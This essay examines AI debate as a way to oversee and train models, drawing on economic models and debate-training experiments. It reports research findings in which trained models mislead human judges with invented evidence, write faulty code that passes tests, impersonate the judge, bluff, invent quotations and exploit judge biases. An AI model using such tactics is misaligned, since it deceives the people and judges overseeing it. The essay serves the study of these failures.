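A persuasive advocate seems less dangerous when an equally persuasive one argues the other side. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford uses an informal version of this idea to reassure readers about elections, arguing that people whom a chatbot persuades in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other direction too. Someone who asks an AI about factory farming may never hear the other side, but a debate ensures that she does.

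As an argument for debate, the idea has five steps:

1. An advocate moves a judge partly through the merit of its case and partly through its persuasive skill.
2. The two advocates are equally skilled.
3. Equal skill pushes the judge equally hard in opposite directions, so it has no effect on the verdict.
4. Only the merits of the two cases are then left to decide the verdict.
5. The better case is therefore more likely to win.

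### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows where the argument can fail. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from an experiment. Suppose side A supports a ban on factory farming and side B opposes it. The judge's leaning towards A is the sum of three things:

log-odds for A = q + (skill of A's advocate − skill of B's advocate) + b

Here q is how far the reasons favour A, and b is the judge's bias towards A. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Zero means an even chance, +1 means about 73% and +3 means about 95%. Negative numbers mean the same chances for the other side.

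Let q be 0.5, so that A has a somewhat better case, and let b be −1, because the judge likes bacon. If she had no bias and neither advocate had any skill, she would choose A 62% of the time. With her bias and two skilled advocates, the results are:

| Who argues | Log-odds for A | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's advocate, with a skill of 3 | +2.5 | 92% |
| Only B's advocate, with a skill of 3 | −3.5 | 3% |
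| Both, with equal skill | −0.5 | 38% |
| Both, and their skill triples her bias | −2.5 | 8% |
| Both, and the debate cuts her bias to a fifth | +0.3 | 57% |

The verdict depends almost entirely on which side the advocate takes when there is only one, but with two equally skilled advocates, A's chance is 38% however skilled they are. Their skill therefore cancels out, which protects the judge from an adviser that could otherwise have led her to almost any verdict.

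But A has the better case and still loses most of the time. The fourth step of the argument leaves out the judge's bias, which remains even when the advocates' skills cancel out. With equally skilled advocates, she reaches the same verdict she would have reached if two people who weren't especially eloquent had given her the same reasons.

In the last two rows of the table, skill can affect the bias. If both advocates notice how much the judge likes bacon, one may describe Sunday breakfasts and the other may promise that she can still enjoy breakfast under the ban. She may end up caring about breakfast far more than she did at the start. Or A's advocate may ask what she would think of a neighbour who kept a dog in a crate, and she may realise that her appetite has been influencing her judgment. A becomes the favourite only if the debate removes more than half of her bias.

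The model counts both a liking for bacon and a considered belief that people matter more than animals as part of b, because both would lower A's chances. Most people would want a debate to weaken the first, but to change the second only if the judge heard a good reason to. Someone who denies that there are moral truths could also object that reasons have no weight apart from the judge's own values, so q and b cannot be separated on a moral question.

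In the model, cancellation could also become more fragile as AI improves. Suppose A's advocate is 10% more skilled than B's. If B's advocate has a skill of 3, this raises A's chance from 38% to 45%. At a skill of 10, A's chance rises to 62%, and at 30 it reaches 92%, as high as if A's advocate had no opponent. This assumes that the gap grows in proportion to skill. It might shrink instead if there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be.

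### Debate as an amplifier

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes debate as an amplifier of the judge's abilities and weaknesses. If a judge will correct a bias once someone points it out, debate could help her reach less biased verdicts than she would alone. But if she likes to hear her prejudices confirmed, she would reward the advocates that confirm them, and a system trained on her verdicts would learn to confirm them more often.

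If this is right, debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition. Debate could have no clear benefit or harm across a very wide range of ability, and the threshold could differ so much between questions that even a strong judge falls below it on many of them.

The model behaves this way if debate multiplies both the reasons and the bias. If debate triples them, the judge who would have chosen A 38% of the time does so only 18% of the time. A judge with a bias of −0.2, hearing the same reasons from the same advocates, goes from choosing A 57% of the time to 71%. The threshold lies where the judge's bias exactly balances the reasons, so it depends on the question as well as the judge, and someone who is fair-minded about immigration may be badly biased about eating meat.

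Experiments on questions with known answers partially support this idea. When Khan and colleagues made the advocates more persuasive, an AI judge became more accurate in debates, as amplification predicts above the threshold. But amplifying a mistaken leaning should push a judge's accuracy well below chance. Debate lowered accuracy only to about chance for Gemma-3-4B, the small model that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026.

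*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an explanation that would fit this result. It tested AI models as judges of competing legal arguments, and model size and reasoning ability did not have the effects the researchers expected. They suggest that a single argument can persuade a model that can't evaluate it, but a model given two competing arguments has to work out which is stronger. If it can't, both should seem equally convincing, and its position should shift less overall. Another trial they report lends this explanation some support.

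A weak judge might therefore look steady in a debate because it failed to follow either side, so its steadiness isn't evidence that it sees through rhetoric. In the model, a judge that follows neither side has a q close to zero, and its verdict depends on bias and luck.

### What happens when people hear both sides

In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported experiments with competing messages on issues such as whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a public rally. Some participants heard the question framed in terms of free speech, some in terms of the risk of violence, and some in terms of both. A single frame could pull people away from their own values, but those who heard both tended to choose the side that matched their values.

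This is close to the third row of the table, where the advocates' skill cancels out and the judge's starting point determines the verdict. It looks better here because the starting point was political values rather than a taste for bacon. If a debate about factory farming had the same effect, our reader would reach a verdict that reflected her values, which is good if those values would survive scrutiny.

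Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) asked one group of people how persuasive they found each frame, then used those ratings to vary the strength of the competing frames they showed to others. Frames of similar strength tended to offset each other, and a strong frame beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. But "strong" meant only that people found the frame persuasive, so these experiments can't show that the better argument wins.

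The large experiments on AI persuasion don't test whether opposing advocates cancel each other out, because each participant met only one persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, compared AI with elite debaters but never had both argue to the same person. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had matched AI persuaders argue both sides of a political or moral question to one person.

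*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) analysed data from 480 people in Japan who took part in something close to a two-sided conversation. Each talked with an AI that encouraged them to do something and with a second AI, called Yuu, that could offer counter-arguments. As the title suggests, people tended to go along when Yuu gave in. In a debate where advocates are free to concede, an honest concession is useful information, but an opponent that concedes too easily would add to the first advocate's influence instead of cancelling it.

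Experiments with factual questions come closer to testing whether equally skilled advocates cancel each other out. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, an opponent prevented many but not all of the mistakes that a single consultant caused. Liu and colleagues added rhetoric to only one side of their detective-story debates, so their results can't show whether equal rhetoric on both sides would cancel out.

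### What economists say about competing advocates

Since the 1980s, economists have studied the related question of whether competition between interested parties brings out the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume that the parties' information is verifiable, so they can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it.

Suppose our reader asks a pork company for its inspection results. If she knows that the company has them and would publish good ones, she can infer from its silence that they are not good. A company with average results then has a reason to publish them, so that she won't mistake them for bad ones. By the same reasoning, a company with poor results should publish to avoid seeming terrible. In the end only companies with the worst results gain nothing by publishing, so she can infer that a silent company is one of them.

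Milgrom and Roberts find that a judge who reasons like this sometimes doesn't need competing advocates, provided she understands the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject. A trusting or poorly informed judge, who takes silence to mean there is nothing to tell, does need help, and competition isn't generally enough. It can be enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

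This is encouraging for debate, where the advocates' interests are completely opposed. But Kovařík and Carey's model shows that opposed interests aren't enough if the honest advocate runs out of turns.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, model advocates who decide what to investigate as well as what to disclose. Their main results follow from the fact that an advocate can always add to what the judge knows but cannot take away what another advocate has already shown her. In their model, increasing competition by making advocates stop colluding, adding more of them, or making their aims less alike never reduces the amount of information revealed.

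Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that more competition may produce different information instead of more of the same, which can leave the judge worse off. For example, she might learn a lot about pig welfare without competition, but a lot about pork prices with it. Neither gives her everything the other does, and she might have needed the first. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that research costs nothing and that every advocate can investigate anything, which rules out cases where a useful fact stays hidden because only one side could have found it.

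Persuaders whose aims are exactly opposed may still leave things out. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that when the world can be in only two states, such as "the ban would work" and "the ban would fail", competition reveals the true one as long as at least one persuader has something at stake. With more states, full disclosure requires a further condition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this condition cannot hold in a standard model when there are more possible states than actions for the judge to choose from.

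A yes-or-no vote on factory farming offers only two choices, while the facts about pigs, prices and imports could combine in thousands of ways. The advocates might therefore tell our reader enough to vote correctly and leave out all the other relevant facts. That would be enough if she wanted only the right verdict, but not if she wanted to understand the question.

### Reasons to appoint advocates at all

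A judge could also investigate for herself. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who does this with one who listens to two opposing parties. He finds that the adversarial procedure works better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

The advantage comes from the burden of proof. If the pork company almost certainly has records of how many sows die in crates, the arbitrator can rule against it on that point unless it produces them. In an earlier working paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures*, Shin (1997) describes the advantage in terms of increasing returns. Each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information. One explanation is that the more likely the company is to have the records, the more the arbitrator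 can infer from its silence.

Assigning the burden of proof is much harder on a moral question. The ban's supporter will say that anyone who confines an animal for life should have to justify it, and its opponent will say the same of anyone who wants to outlaw a livelihood. Neither side is hiding records, so Shin's reason for putting the burden on the better-informed party doesn't help. A judge who places the burden on one side has already taken a position on part of the moral question.

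Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a different reason for having two sides, based on the incentive to look for arguments. Suppose a government pays a single adviser only when the adviser's findings change its policy. Once the adviser has found a strong argument for a ban, finding an equally strong argument against it would leave the policy unchanged and the adviser unpaid. Two advisers, each paid for advancing one cause, both have a reason to keep looking.

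*Sequential Advocacy* (2003) applies the same logic and adds a reason for a government to have its two advisers search in turn. When both search at once, what one finds affects whether the other's search is still worthwhile. The advocates in most AI debates similarly speak in turn.

Training can bias an AI much as a salary can bias a person. If a developer rewards an AI adviser for giving people clear answers, the adviser gains little by finding a consideration that makes the answer less clear. An advocate for the other side is rewarded for finding it. This case for debate is stronger than the cancellation argument in one respect, because the advocates don't have to be equally skilled, only skilled enough to find something the other side left out.

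### Why moral reasons are harder to disclose

None of these economic models has a term for eloquence. The judge may be naive about the parties' motives, but only information changes her mind. The models therefore deal with whether competition brings out facts that one side would rather hide, and are little help in judging whether two skilled speakers neutralise each other's rhetoric.

They also depend on facts that an advocate can prove. An inspection report, for example, exists before the debate starts, and anyone who doubts it can ask to see the original. An advocate who claims that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's has no such document to show.

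Silence is also less informative about moral reasons than about facts. When a company fails to produce an inspection report, our reader can suspect that it is hiding something. But an advocate can nearly always produce some reply to a moral argument, even a bad one, so our reader will rarely encounter a silence she can learn from.

In another respect, moral reasons are easier to disclose than facts. Our reader must trust someone about conditions on a distant farm, but if an advocate points out that the reader's own argument about pigs would also apply to babies, she can check the comparison by thinking about it. Competition might therefore be good at bringing moral considerations into the open, since each advocate has a reason to mention the ones its opponent would rather avoid.

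Even if the advocates listed every consideration, they still couldn't reveal how much each one should count. She would weigh them by her existing values, as participants did in Sniderman and Theriault's experiments.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's observation that an advocate can only add to what the judge knows also fails for real people, because it depends on a judge who takes in every new piece of information perfectly. A tired reader may lose track of a good argument after twenty distracting ones, and an obfuscated argument can leave her less sure of something she was right to believe.

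### Equal models may not be equal advocates

Irving and colleagues recognised that debate requires advocates of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger advocate may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. They propose using the same model on both sides, so that neither advocate has knowledge or abilities that the other lacks.

Using two copies of the same model doesn't make them equally good at arguing for their assigned sides, because the model's training may have prepared it better for one side. All four models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. A copy assigned to argue against those beliefs would be at a disadvantage.

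Some positions are also easier for anyone to argue, whether or not they are right. A single sow in a crate makes a vivid story, while a small increase in the price of eggs for millions of families does not, even if the total cost is large. In other debates, whoever defends the status quo may have the advantage, because the judge can easily picture the present but has to imagine the alternative.

A developer could try to remove the effect of differences in skill by having the advocates swap sides. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest holding two debates to offset the advantage of speaking first or last, with each advocate going first once and the judge deciding which did better overall. Suppose two models with skills of 3 and 2 debate the ban in front of the bacon-loving judge. A wins 62% of the time when the better advocate defends it and 18% of the time when the worse one does. Averaging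 the log-odds gives −0.5, or a 38% chance that A wins, the same as if the advocates had been equally skilled.

Swapping sides cancels only the skill that an advocate takes with it to the other side. If both models argue one point better for the ban because supporting it comes more naturally to them, swapping won't remove that point. The average becomes +0.5, and A wins 62% of the time. The result would look the same if both models argued equally well for either side and the reasons for the ban were stronger.

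### What neither advocate mentions

Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things. Suppose the model learned an outdated figure for how many pigs die on the way to slaughter. The copy arguing for the ban cites the figure, and the copy arguing against the ban doesn't object because it learned the same one. Our reader may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the figure is sound. It would be some evidence if the opponent were a separate model that would have caught the mistake 80% of the time, but it is almost no evidence when the opponent is a copy.

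The same can happen with a moral argument. If training has left the model with a poor grasp of religious objections to factory farming, the copy that supports the ban won't raise them, and the copy that opposes it has no reason to. Equal skill doesn't correct this omission, so in the log-odds model the missing argument never becomes part of q.

Advocates may also leave out a fact because it would hurt both their cases. Suppose the ban would change very little, because most large farms could comply by making small adjustments. The supporter has promised that it will end a great evil and the opponent has predicted ruinous food prices, so neither wants to admit how little it would change. The most useful fact in the debate may then go unmentioned. Using two different models wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from the assigned positions.

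Using different models should help with shared blind spots, and Collina and colleagues offer a theory of how much. They imagine a user called Alice who consults several AI systems, all called Bob, whose aims all differ slightly from hers. In one example, Alice is a doctor, and each Bob aims both to get her patients good treatment and to sell one drug company's products. One company's sale is another's loss, so if every relevant company has a Bob, these commercial interests cancel out when Alice averages the Bobs' aims, leaving only the interest in good treatment.

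More generally, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted mixture of the systems' aims comes close to Alice's, though she doesn't have to know the weights. They prove that, under further assumptions about what she can learn from talking to the systems, competition lets her do about as well as she would with a single AI that fully shared her aims. In this precise sense, biased advisers can cancel each other out, but that depends on how their biases differ, and equal skill alone would not be enough.

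They also tested whether such mixtures exist. A language model with a hand-written prompt played the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 AI personas, made by rewording the same prompt, judged them too. The best mixture matched the simulated human's judgments substantially better than the best single persona did. The best mixture could not have done worse, since a mixture can put all its weight on one persona, so the mixture's advantage matters only for its size. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used mixtures of AI answers to approximate real people's answers to opinion polls.

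In the experiment with reworded prompts, versions of one model may have corrected each other because the personas were variations on the prompt they were supposed to match. Their errors could scatter around the right answer and average out. But if the model itself undervalues something that matters to our reader, every version may err in the same direction. For example, if every version gives too little weight to pigs, combining their advice won't correct the error.

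A developer therefore has to choose between two copies of one model, which are well matched in general skill but share their blind spots, and models from different companies. Different models are more likely to notice each other's omissions, although they have probably learned from much of the same text. They may also differ a lot in skill, as o3 and Gemini did in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues. Having them debate twice and swap sides would offset most of that difference, but our reader would have to read two debates before voting.

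## Does training advocates to win teach them to reason well or to exploit the judge?

In most of the debates described so far, the advocates were models whose training was finished, so the judge's verdict didn't change them. Irving and colleagues wanted developers to train the advocates on the verdicts, so that whatever helped an advocate win would become more common in later debates.

A judge's consistent mistakes matter much more when the judge is used to train an advocate. Suppose a judge of debates about factory farming sides with the advocate who mentions a family farm 55% of the time when the arguments are equally good. A model that has finished training might mention a family farm in one debate out of ten, so this bias would rarely decide a verdict. During training, however, the advocate wins slightly more often when it mentions one, and each win is used to adjust the model to produce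 more statements like those it just made. After thousands of debates, the advocate may bring up a family farm every time. This can happen without anyone intending it or the advocate understanding why it works. Good arguments also win more often than bad ones, so training can strengthen both good reasoning and the habit of exploiting the judge's bias.

### Training on approval alone

Developers already train chatbots on people's approval, but without an opponent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

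"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes training a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the story in front of them. Training with a scoring model based on general chatbot ratings raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 70% of the wrong answers after training, up from 47%. The model had learned to select convenient evidence, invent evidence, and build consistent arguments with subtle flaws. In a separate programming experiment, a model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people used to check them.

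This became a well-known result, but it may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs could explain much of it. The software had cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer, and the scoring model was not given the stories. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, accuracy rose along with the score. They did not repeat the tests with people, and still accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from the scoring model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check.

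The problems Chandna and colleagues identified make the experiment a poor model of how companies train chatbots, but it may still fairly represent training on moral verdicts, where the scorer can reward an argument only for sounding right.

### Adding an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear success in training advocates on verdicts, also in 2024. The advocates, copies of a small Llama 3 model, debated stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. At each turn, the advocate being trained wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that advocate's side, whether or not that side was correct.

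The trained model won 67% of its debates against versions from various stages of training, compared with 31% for the version it started from. The judge was about four points more accurate when the trained advocates debated each other. Consultants trained in a similar way became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the advocates quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultants quoted 70% less, though that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers also tested both on a judge that wasn't used in training. The versions of the advocate that did best with the original judge also did best with the new one, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge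 used to train them.

A likely explanation is that a baseless claim looks worse beside a quotation that contradicts it. This gives some support to training with debate, but the effect depends on advocates having a story to quote, and in a moral debate they have none.

### Mathematics with a critic

In 2026, two groups of researchers trained models to debate solutions to mathematics problems. In both, one advocate, the solver, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, attacked it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers had the correct answers, but in the debates they used them only to measure progress.

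Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, contrast their results with the earlier experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That critic attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

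The solver improved even though its judge got worse. This is possible because a solver can learn from an unfair judge as long as correct solutions still do better than incorrect ones, even if both usually lose. The published results come from a single run of each version, and the solver could already solve most of the problems before training, so the improvement is only tentative evidence for debate.

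Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in a competition for strong American school students. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon rose above it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

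The researchers compared four versions:

- **Solver alone:** The judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Solver and critic:** The judge also reads a short criticism of the solution.
- **Solver, critic and rebuttal:** The solver answers the criticism before the judge decides.
- **Answer key:** Software rewards the solver for correct answers, with no judge involved. This shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

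When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the correct answers less and less well. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the solver trained with the answer key, so adding the critic closed a little under half the gap between training alone and training with the key.

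The two-point difference in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis overstates its certainty because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key would see only the judge's growing approval and not know when to stop training.

Slower training may explain some of that stability. Training with a critic required much smaller adjustments to the model, and only half of the training went into writing solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held steady, so slower training probably isn't the whole explanation.

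### What the advocates learned

The solver that trained alone learned to win by impersonating the judge or an opponent in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared that some problems were flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

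With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The critic usefully learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also learned to quibble about wording, for example by objecting that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex.

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that its "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". Early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Training rewarded both critics only when the judge rejected the solution, and that reward affected their behavior more than the instructions did. An advocate told to argue fairly about factory farming would probably also stop doing so if developers then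 trained it only to win.

The results also depended on capping the critic at 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a cap, the critic wrote more and more, won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and made the solver's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the advocates. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

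The limits did not make the critic honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say it used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They would like it to act more like a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case as well as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They can accept a critic that lies, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer.

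This is reasonable if the aim is to produce a trustworthy adviser. It doesn't work for someone who wants to watch the debate before voting on a farming ban, because she would also be listening to the critic, and the training that makes the adviser more honest could make the critic less so.

Kenton and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first. The critic then bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capitals and made accusations of its own. Yet the weakened judge was most reliable when it read all three turns, and it was then nearly as good for training as the stronger judge had been with two. A debate can therefore improve the verdicts even when both advocates behave badly. These verdicts were about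 mathematics, though, where the judge could ignore the rhetoric and check a calculation.

Rewarding the critic for being right might have made it behave better. The researchers tried this separately, using the answer key. A critic that only had to classify solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved very slowly. It's unclear why, but the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn what worked. If so, training can fail to reward honest persuasion even when the model can identify the correct answer and the developer wants it to tell the truth.

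It is also unclear how much the critic needs to be trained. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that never changed worked no better than using none. They also cite Gould and others (2026), who imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the most successful. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but improving the critic added little. If an untrained critic were good enough, developers could avoid teaching it to hack the judge.

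### Wei Dai's question

All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. A developer who trained advocates on verdicts about factory farming could evaluate the advocates only by the judge's approval.

Wei Dai has asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish philosophy optimised for persuasion from correct philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. If the judge finds both equally convincing, both earn the same reward, and there is no answer key to check them against afterwards.

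Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, where he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Training on a judge's verdicts is one reason to expect such a gap, because developers can correct the judge's mistakes much more easily in those subjects than in philosophy.

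#### Warn the reader

One reply is that an AI could recognise a one-sided argument even if it couldn't tell whether the conclusion was true. Suppose a reader receives an eloquent essay in favour of a ban. Her own AI could tell her that a different essay would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one. It could also write the counterarguments for her.

This assumes that her AI knows the counterarguments and that the essay hasn't persuaded the AI too. Dai objects that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the AI could truthfully give the same warning about every essay, including the correct ones. Reading the counterarguments would expose her to more persuasion, which may be no safer than the essay. The warning would help her only if bad essays were easier to oppose convincingly than good ones, which is much like the hope behind debate.

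#### Penalise persuasion for wrong conclusions

Another proposal is to train the AI on people's reactions as usual, but reverse the reward when they approve of a conclusion that is provably wrong. The AI would then lose points for convincing people of a false theorem. The aim is a system that is good at making correct arguments and bad at making incorrect ones sound convincing.

This would help with moral questions only if the AI also showed restraint where nobody can prove it wrong. It might instead learn to recognise the questions that developers can check and be unconvincing only on those. There is some reason to think that habits spread, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks could become less trustworthy in general.

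Adding moral questions with agreed answers would do little to solve this, because the AI would hardly ever convince anyone of the wrong answer and so would rarely be penalized. The mistakes that matter most are the ones people would currently approve of, and a developer who makes the same mistakes would reward the AI for them.

#### Rely on skills learned elsewhere

Perhaps developers don't need to train AI on moral verdicts. A system that has learned to reason carefully about mathematics, science and law might reason carefully about ethics too, just as people who are good at one kind of argument are often good at another. On this view, the lack of an answer key for moral questions is a smaller obstacle than Dai supposes. Dai finds it plausible that AI systems will be able to do the kind of philosophical reasoning people do, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident enough to stop worrying.

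Kenton and colleagues found, encouragingly, that training a solver on the judge's verdicts overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. The solver ended up about as accurate as one with normal instructions. They suggest that solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending mistakes. That could also be true for factual claims about pig farms, but less so for disputes about values.

Another result from Kenton and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained on the answer key improved much more on the problems it had practised than on new ones. For the solver trained on the judge's approval, the difference was small. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. Their reason is that a judge may make the same mistake on every question,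 while each problem needs its own mathematics. So if any skill carries over from mathematics to ethics, it could be the skill of convincing judges.

#### Use a stronger judge as the answer key

Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend debate to tasks without clear answers. They suggest training with small models, then checking the results with a more powerful model that was kept out of the training. This could reveal whether the advocates learned to exploit the small judge, as long as the powerful model doesn't make the same mistakes. For moral questions, the check also assumes that the powerful model has better moral judgment, which is hard to establish without already knowing some of the answers.

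A 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast discusses whether people could tell that an AI was better than them at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate work beyond one's own level. It also raises the concern that rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird could lock in something mediocre. An eighteenth-century developer who checked an AI's moral views this way would probably have marked it down for arguing that women should vote.

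## Which rules for advocates favour reasons over rhetoric?

Kenton and colleagues told an AI critic to put the truth before winning, but then trained it to win, and it soon stopped conceding. A rule for advocates therefore needs something to enforce it. Software can enforce a 100-word limit, and a fact-checker can remove an invented study, but asking an advocate to be fair achieves little if being unfair helps it win.

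Researchers have tested some rules and only proposed others, but apparently never with people judging AI debates on moral questions.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Commit to a position in advance | Tested on images of digits |
| Speak simultaneously | Tested on moral questions, with an AI judge |
| Limit length and speed | Word limits tested on mathematics |
| Check quotations and facts | Used in debates on factual questions |
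| Rewrite both cases in one neutral style | Not tested in a debate |
| Answer questions and the strongest objection | Judges' questions tested on stories, the duty to answer untested |
| Concede, or choose a side | Tried on factual questions |
| Hide the judge's views | Tested on moral questions, but only for its effect on which side advocates choose |
| Separate facts from values | Not tested |
| Apply each principle to awkward cases | Not tested |

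### Committing to a position in advance

Irving and colleagues found in an experiment with digits that a liar does much worse if it has to name its answer before the debate. A moral position is harder to specify than a digit. "Factory farming should end" could mean a ban next year, a ban in thirty years, or a campaign to change what shoppers buy. An advocate committed only to that sentence can defend the mildest reading when challenged, then return to the boldest in its closing statement.

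In their 2026 experiment on science and technology, Carro and colleagues similarly worried that advocates trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and differ only in wording, so they made each one keep to a line of argument that fitted a general stance. In a debate about farming, the commitment should cover which farms would close, by when, and who would pay.

The drawback of fixing an advocate's position is that the advocate can't adopt a better proposal it thinks of halfway through. Someone who wants advice could let it change its position if it announces and explains the change, but a clever advocate might then present every retreat as open-mindedness.

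### Speaking at the same time

When AI advocates took turns arguing about moral dilemmas in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the AI judge usually favoured the second speaker, which had the last word. Order can matter even when advocates only reveal true evidence. In Irving and colleagues' four-pixel digit game, the honest advocate won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the liar had to commit in advance, those rates were 83.8% and 86.7%, so committing may also reduce the second speaker's advantage.

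The usual remedy for order effects is to have both advocates write each turn at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. Experimenters can then show the turns in either order, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026 by turning 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. This wouldn't work if the advocates took turns in sequence, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers. But swapping the order only balances the results over many debates, since someone who reads a single debate still reads one side first.

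The advantage can go to the first speaker rather than the last. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker among AI systems that discuss a question in turn and then vote on it themselves. In those discussions, only the first speaker gives its opening answer before seeing anyone else's.

Irving and colleagues also suggest a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go, although they don't know how to ask judges for scores that would make this work. A simpler rule is to ban new evidence from the final turn. Liu and colleagues did this in all their debates about detective stories, so we can't tell from their results how much the ban helped. An advocate could evade it by mentioning a point briefly at the start and explaining its importance only at the end.

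### What a reply gives away

When advocates take turns, a reader can learn from how an advocate chooses to reply. This advantage is partly lost when they argue simultaneously. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study this with a small mathematical model in *Debates and Decisions*. The model has five equally weighted considerations, each favouring one side or the other. The listener wants to choose the side that most of them favour, but has time to hear only two arguments. The advocates know all five considerations and cannot lie.

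There are 32 possible combinations of considerations. Glazer and Rubinstein work out how many would lead the listener to the wrong answer under the best possible rule for each kind of debate:

- **Speaking in turn:** 3
- **One advocate giving both arguments:** 4
- **Speaking simultaneously:** 5, on average

A single advocate does surprisingly well because the listener can set conditions on which arguments persuade her. If she accepted any two arguments, she would be wrong in 10 of the 32 cases. Instead, she can divide the considerations into a group of three and a group of two, and insist that both arguments come from the same group. An advocate with at least three considerations on its side can always meet this condition, while an advocate with only two often can't.

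When the advocates speak in turn, the best rule specifies which replies count. If the first advocate raises consideration 1, for example, the second might win only by showing that consideration 2 is on its side. Raising consideration 3 instead wouldn't be enough, even though it carries equal weight, because it suggests that consideration 2 isn't on the second advocate's side.

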